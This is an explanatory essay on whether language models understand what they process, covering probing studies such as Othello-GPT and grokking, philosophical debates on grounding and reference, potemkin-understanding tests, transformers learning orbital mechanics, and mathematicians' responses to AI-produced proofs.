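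The next grade is understanding the state of the world, in which the model links features into facts and can update them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on move lists from the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules. Each move can flip several discs from one colour to the other, so a list of moves does not directly give the current position. The researchers left a quarter of the possible games, all those that began with one opening, out of the training data, and the model still chose legal moves in them.

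Neel Nanda and colleagues could later read nearly every square of the board from the network with a simple probe, once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers altered the internal record of a disc, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board. But it seemed to rely less on this record near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules of thumb take less computation once few squares remain.

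In principled understanding, the highest grade, the model replaces many separate facts with one compact procedure that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, the late shift from memorising to generalising that Zhang and colleagues' model also went through. In the best-known case, a small transformer learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, which gives 113², or 12,769, possible sums. Nanda and colleagues found that the network stopped depending on memorised sums. Instead, it represented each number as a rotation and added two numbers by combining their rotations. This method worked for every sum, including those absent from training.

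These grades concern the grasp of connections, and Beckmann and Queloz do not present them as evidence of consciousness. They also stress that a network can use a compact procedure for one task and shallow associations for the next, so they ask which mechanism handles a given task rather than placing a whole model on the scale.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a reason to doubt how significant Othello-GPT's internal board is. They tested whether models trained on Othello would use the board when learning a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the models on a few examples and examined their predictions for other games. A model that uses the board should give the same label to two games that have reached the same position, and often give different labels to games that have reached different positions.

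Researchers scored models on treating the same board alike and on telling different boards apart, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. Before any Othello training, a transformer scored 0.71 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second. After training on 20 million games, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. Four other network designs improved on the first measure, but all five designs, including the transformer, got worse on the second. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves.

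That error is consistent with the training, which rewarded the models only for predicting moves. Both sets of findings can be true, because a network may keep a record of the board that it can use to choose moves, yet not rely on that record when the task changes. A person who understands the position, by contrast, can also say who has more discs along the edge.

### How can a word reach the world?

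The relations a model combines may still only connect words to other words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning a language from a dictionary written only in that language, where every definition uses more unexplained words. He called it the grounding problem, and it is the general form of the octopus argument.

One answer relies on Saul Kripke's theory of names. Many people who use the name "Feynman" know only that he was a physicist, which does not distinguish him from other physicists. They still refer to Feynman because they learned the name from others, in a chain that goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community that uses them.

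Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe several ways around this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design serves in place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries and printing presses, whose words have meaning because people wrote the originals. Their comparison is harder to apply when a model invents a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn from keyboard characters, because the name has no earlier use to give it meaning. They suggest that we may have reason to credit the model with intentions in such cases.

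Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can make a model's internal states about the world. People rate a model's answers partly on whether they are true, and fine-tuning strengthens the internal states that lead to higher ratings. On their account, those states then have the function of tracking facts about the world, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and a model whose state fails to match the facts has made an error. If this is right, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. The argument depends on what the raters reward. Communications of the ACM notes that they may favour answers without promoting truthfulness, in which case the internal states would have a different function.

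These answers make it plausible that a model's words refer to things, but they do much less to show that the model understands. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a recorded announcement of the next station also refers to the station, though the recording understands nothing. Inherited reference still helps with combination. If "doctor" and "bell" already refer to a real doctor and a real bell, the conclusion that the doctor never heard the bell is true or false of the world, and a reader can check it.

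### Tradition and the rules of reasoning

Some researchers accept that models do little more than recombine, but deny that this makes them very different from people. In a March talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) describes generative AI as a system that retrieves and synthesises information by following formulas. He argues that much of human culture is also formulaic and that formulas are handed down as traditions, so these models are a mechanised form of tradition. His sources include Albert Lord's study of singers who composed long epics as they performed, using stock phrases and scenes, and who could produce a new song without inventing any phrases.

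Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect, which Barzun described as "intelligence stored up and made into habits of discipline". The alphabet took repeated acts of intelligence to create, but a child can use it without repeating them. A pupil who multiplies two long numbers likewise uses a method that took centuries to develop. On this view, much of the apparent understanding in a model's answer belongs to the people who devised its methods. Ruis and colleagues' results fit this view, since the training documents that contributed to correct slope calculations showed the standard formula.

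The view accounts less well for the clock arithmetic, because that network learned the method of rotations from examples of sums alone. The view also doesn't explain how a singer chooses among the stock phrases. In Barzun's terms, finding a new use for an inherited tool takes live intelligence, and some steps in the 2026 proofs put inherited tools to new uses.

Millière and Buckner take a different middle position, arguing that the answer depends on the standard for reasoning. On Paul Boghossian's account, a person reasons only when they take the premises to support the conclusion. A model without beliefs cannot meet that standard, however good its proofs are. A distinction drawn by Nicholas Shea provides a less demanding standard. Completing "curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the step from "all A are B" and "this is an A" to "this is a B" works for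 any A and B. A system that uses the second kind of procedure comes closer to reasoning.

Experiments have found such general procedures in transformers, and have also found that what the models know can interfere with them. For example, the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers has a true conclusion that does not follow, since the same reasoning would make cows flowers. People often accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models. Another group found that models have a general mechanism for this kind of argument, but that their knowledge of the world could override it. Such a mistake therefore does not prove that a system lacks the rule, unless we are willing to say the same of people.

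### Correct definitions and failed examples

Teachers test understanding with a few well-chosen questions, assuming that a student who answers them correctly has grasped the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question whether this assumption holds for models. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example or statement as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is correct. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has an incorrect interpretation. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

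Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and wrong examples, so asking for the definition exposes the mistake. A model's errors may not be consistent in this way. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

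Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they gave a correct definition, they misjudged about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this study because students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and because the researchers tested no people for comparison. It also objects that the researchers doubled some error rates so that guessing would score 1. That objection is fair for judging examples, where the published rate is 0.55, but the post also wrongly halves the other two rates, which the researchers had not doubled. Its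 author accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation.

Two further tests need no human grader. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. In the other, it wrote a new question about a concept, answered it either correctly or with a deliberate small mistake, and later graded the answer. The table shows, with the doubling removed, how often the model's later judgment disagreed with what it had set out to write.

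| Model | Examples | Answers to its own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were almost perfectly consistent about examples but no better at grading their own answers. The grading test may partly measure something other than understanding, because a model that tries to write a subtly wrong answer may accidentally write a correct one. It would then disagree with the intended grade even though it understands the concept.

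All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. For newer models too, a high exam score is good evidence about similar exam questions, but researchers need separate evidence before they infer that a model can use the same concepts elsewhere.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the Sun and the planet, proportional to

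m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, which ellipses do not. Vafa and colleagues asked which of the two a transformer would learn. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave four different formulas, none of which made physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, so the search method did not cause the failure. The transformer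 had apparently learned local rules that worked for orbits but not for forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the data was split into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than those for distant ones. The trained model had recovered only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as a set of blurred clouds. Because it could not measure distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

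Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave their transformers plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A transformer given a long stretch of past positions fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force.

Newton's laws explain why a short memory is enough. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the Sun and Δt is a short time, then

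r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line. The last term subtracts the effect of the Sun's pull, where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Someone who knows the force can therefore predict the next position from two past ones, but someone who only fits curves needs more, because they don't know the size, elongation or direction of the planet's ellipse around the Sun.

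A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's account, and the original failure does not show a limit of the architecture. But the researchers chose the short memory because they already knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only recent positions. Training the network to predict accurately was not enough to get it from Kepler's account to Newton's, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

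Vafa and others found a similar weakness in a model trained on taxi journeys in New York. According to Communications of the ACM, the model planned usable routes, but the map implied by its internal state included nonexistent flyovers and connections between streets. These flaws mattered when the researchers added road closures and diversions, because the model then produced impossible routes.

Early results suggest that a system may also identify a principle and still be unable to apply it accurately enough to predict well. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports tests in which AI systems investigated simulated universes, some with altered physical laws. With altered gravity, four of five systems found the correct exponent, about 2.3 instead of Newton's 2, but only one of the five passed a long-range prediction test. The reverse happened in five runs with an unusual law of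 drag, where all five systems predicted the motion well but only one identified the law. These figures come from an unfinished experiment with 20 usable trials.

### Whose understanding does a proof serve?

In mathematics, the dispute has been more about what people will understand than about what models understand. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

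Until recently, solving a famous mathematical problem also advanced understanding. The solution usually required new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of solutions will disrupt this process. They write that without mathematicians to develop them, ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive".

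Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this but doubts that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians seek concepts in order to solve problems, he writes, and others solve problems in order to reach concepts. He also gives an example of what people gain from an attempt that fails. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by writing down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

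| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He noticed that nth powers always end in a constant row, equal to n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He had not proved the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later met it in lessons, a benefit that a child given the finished proof would have missed.

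Gowers also leads a group that studies how people find proofs and hopes to teach computers to do the same. He acknowledges that language models now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights. The models reached the same level of performance in a different way, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring human-like understanding from a human-like result.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper disagreement. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because a truth can be useful to people who do not understand it. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with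 the medallists about the value of understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results. He thinks the declaration should have demanded that they change.

Zador offers an explanation of why a checked proof can leave people unsatisfied. He argues that the feeling of understanding comes from compression, or having "a theory small enough to run in your head". Newton's law of gravity, for example, fits on one line. A theory too large to hold in mind may predict just as well, but it does not give people that feeling. A proof that nobody can follow may be the mathematical equivalent of such a theory.

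Zador's account is about a feeling, which can be mistaken, but compression also matters for grasping how things depend on one another. The network that learned clock arithmetic replaced thousands of separate sums with one method and could then do new sums. How much compression is needed depends on how much a mind can hold at once, so a model might grasp an argument that is too long for any person.

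Researchers could test a model for that kind of grasp without asking whether it is conscious. They could remove or weaken one assumption of a long theorem, then ask the model which steps of the proof would fail and how to repair them. A model that grasped the argument should be able to answer most of these questions quickly, while one that had only found steps that lead to the conclusion would have to search again from the beginning. The proof checker Lean could verify the repairs.
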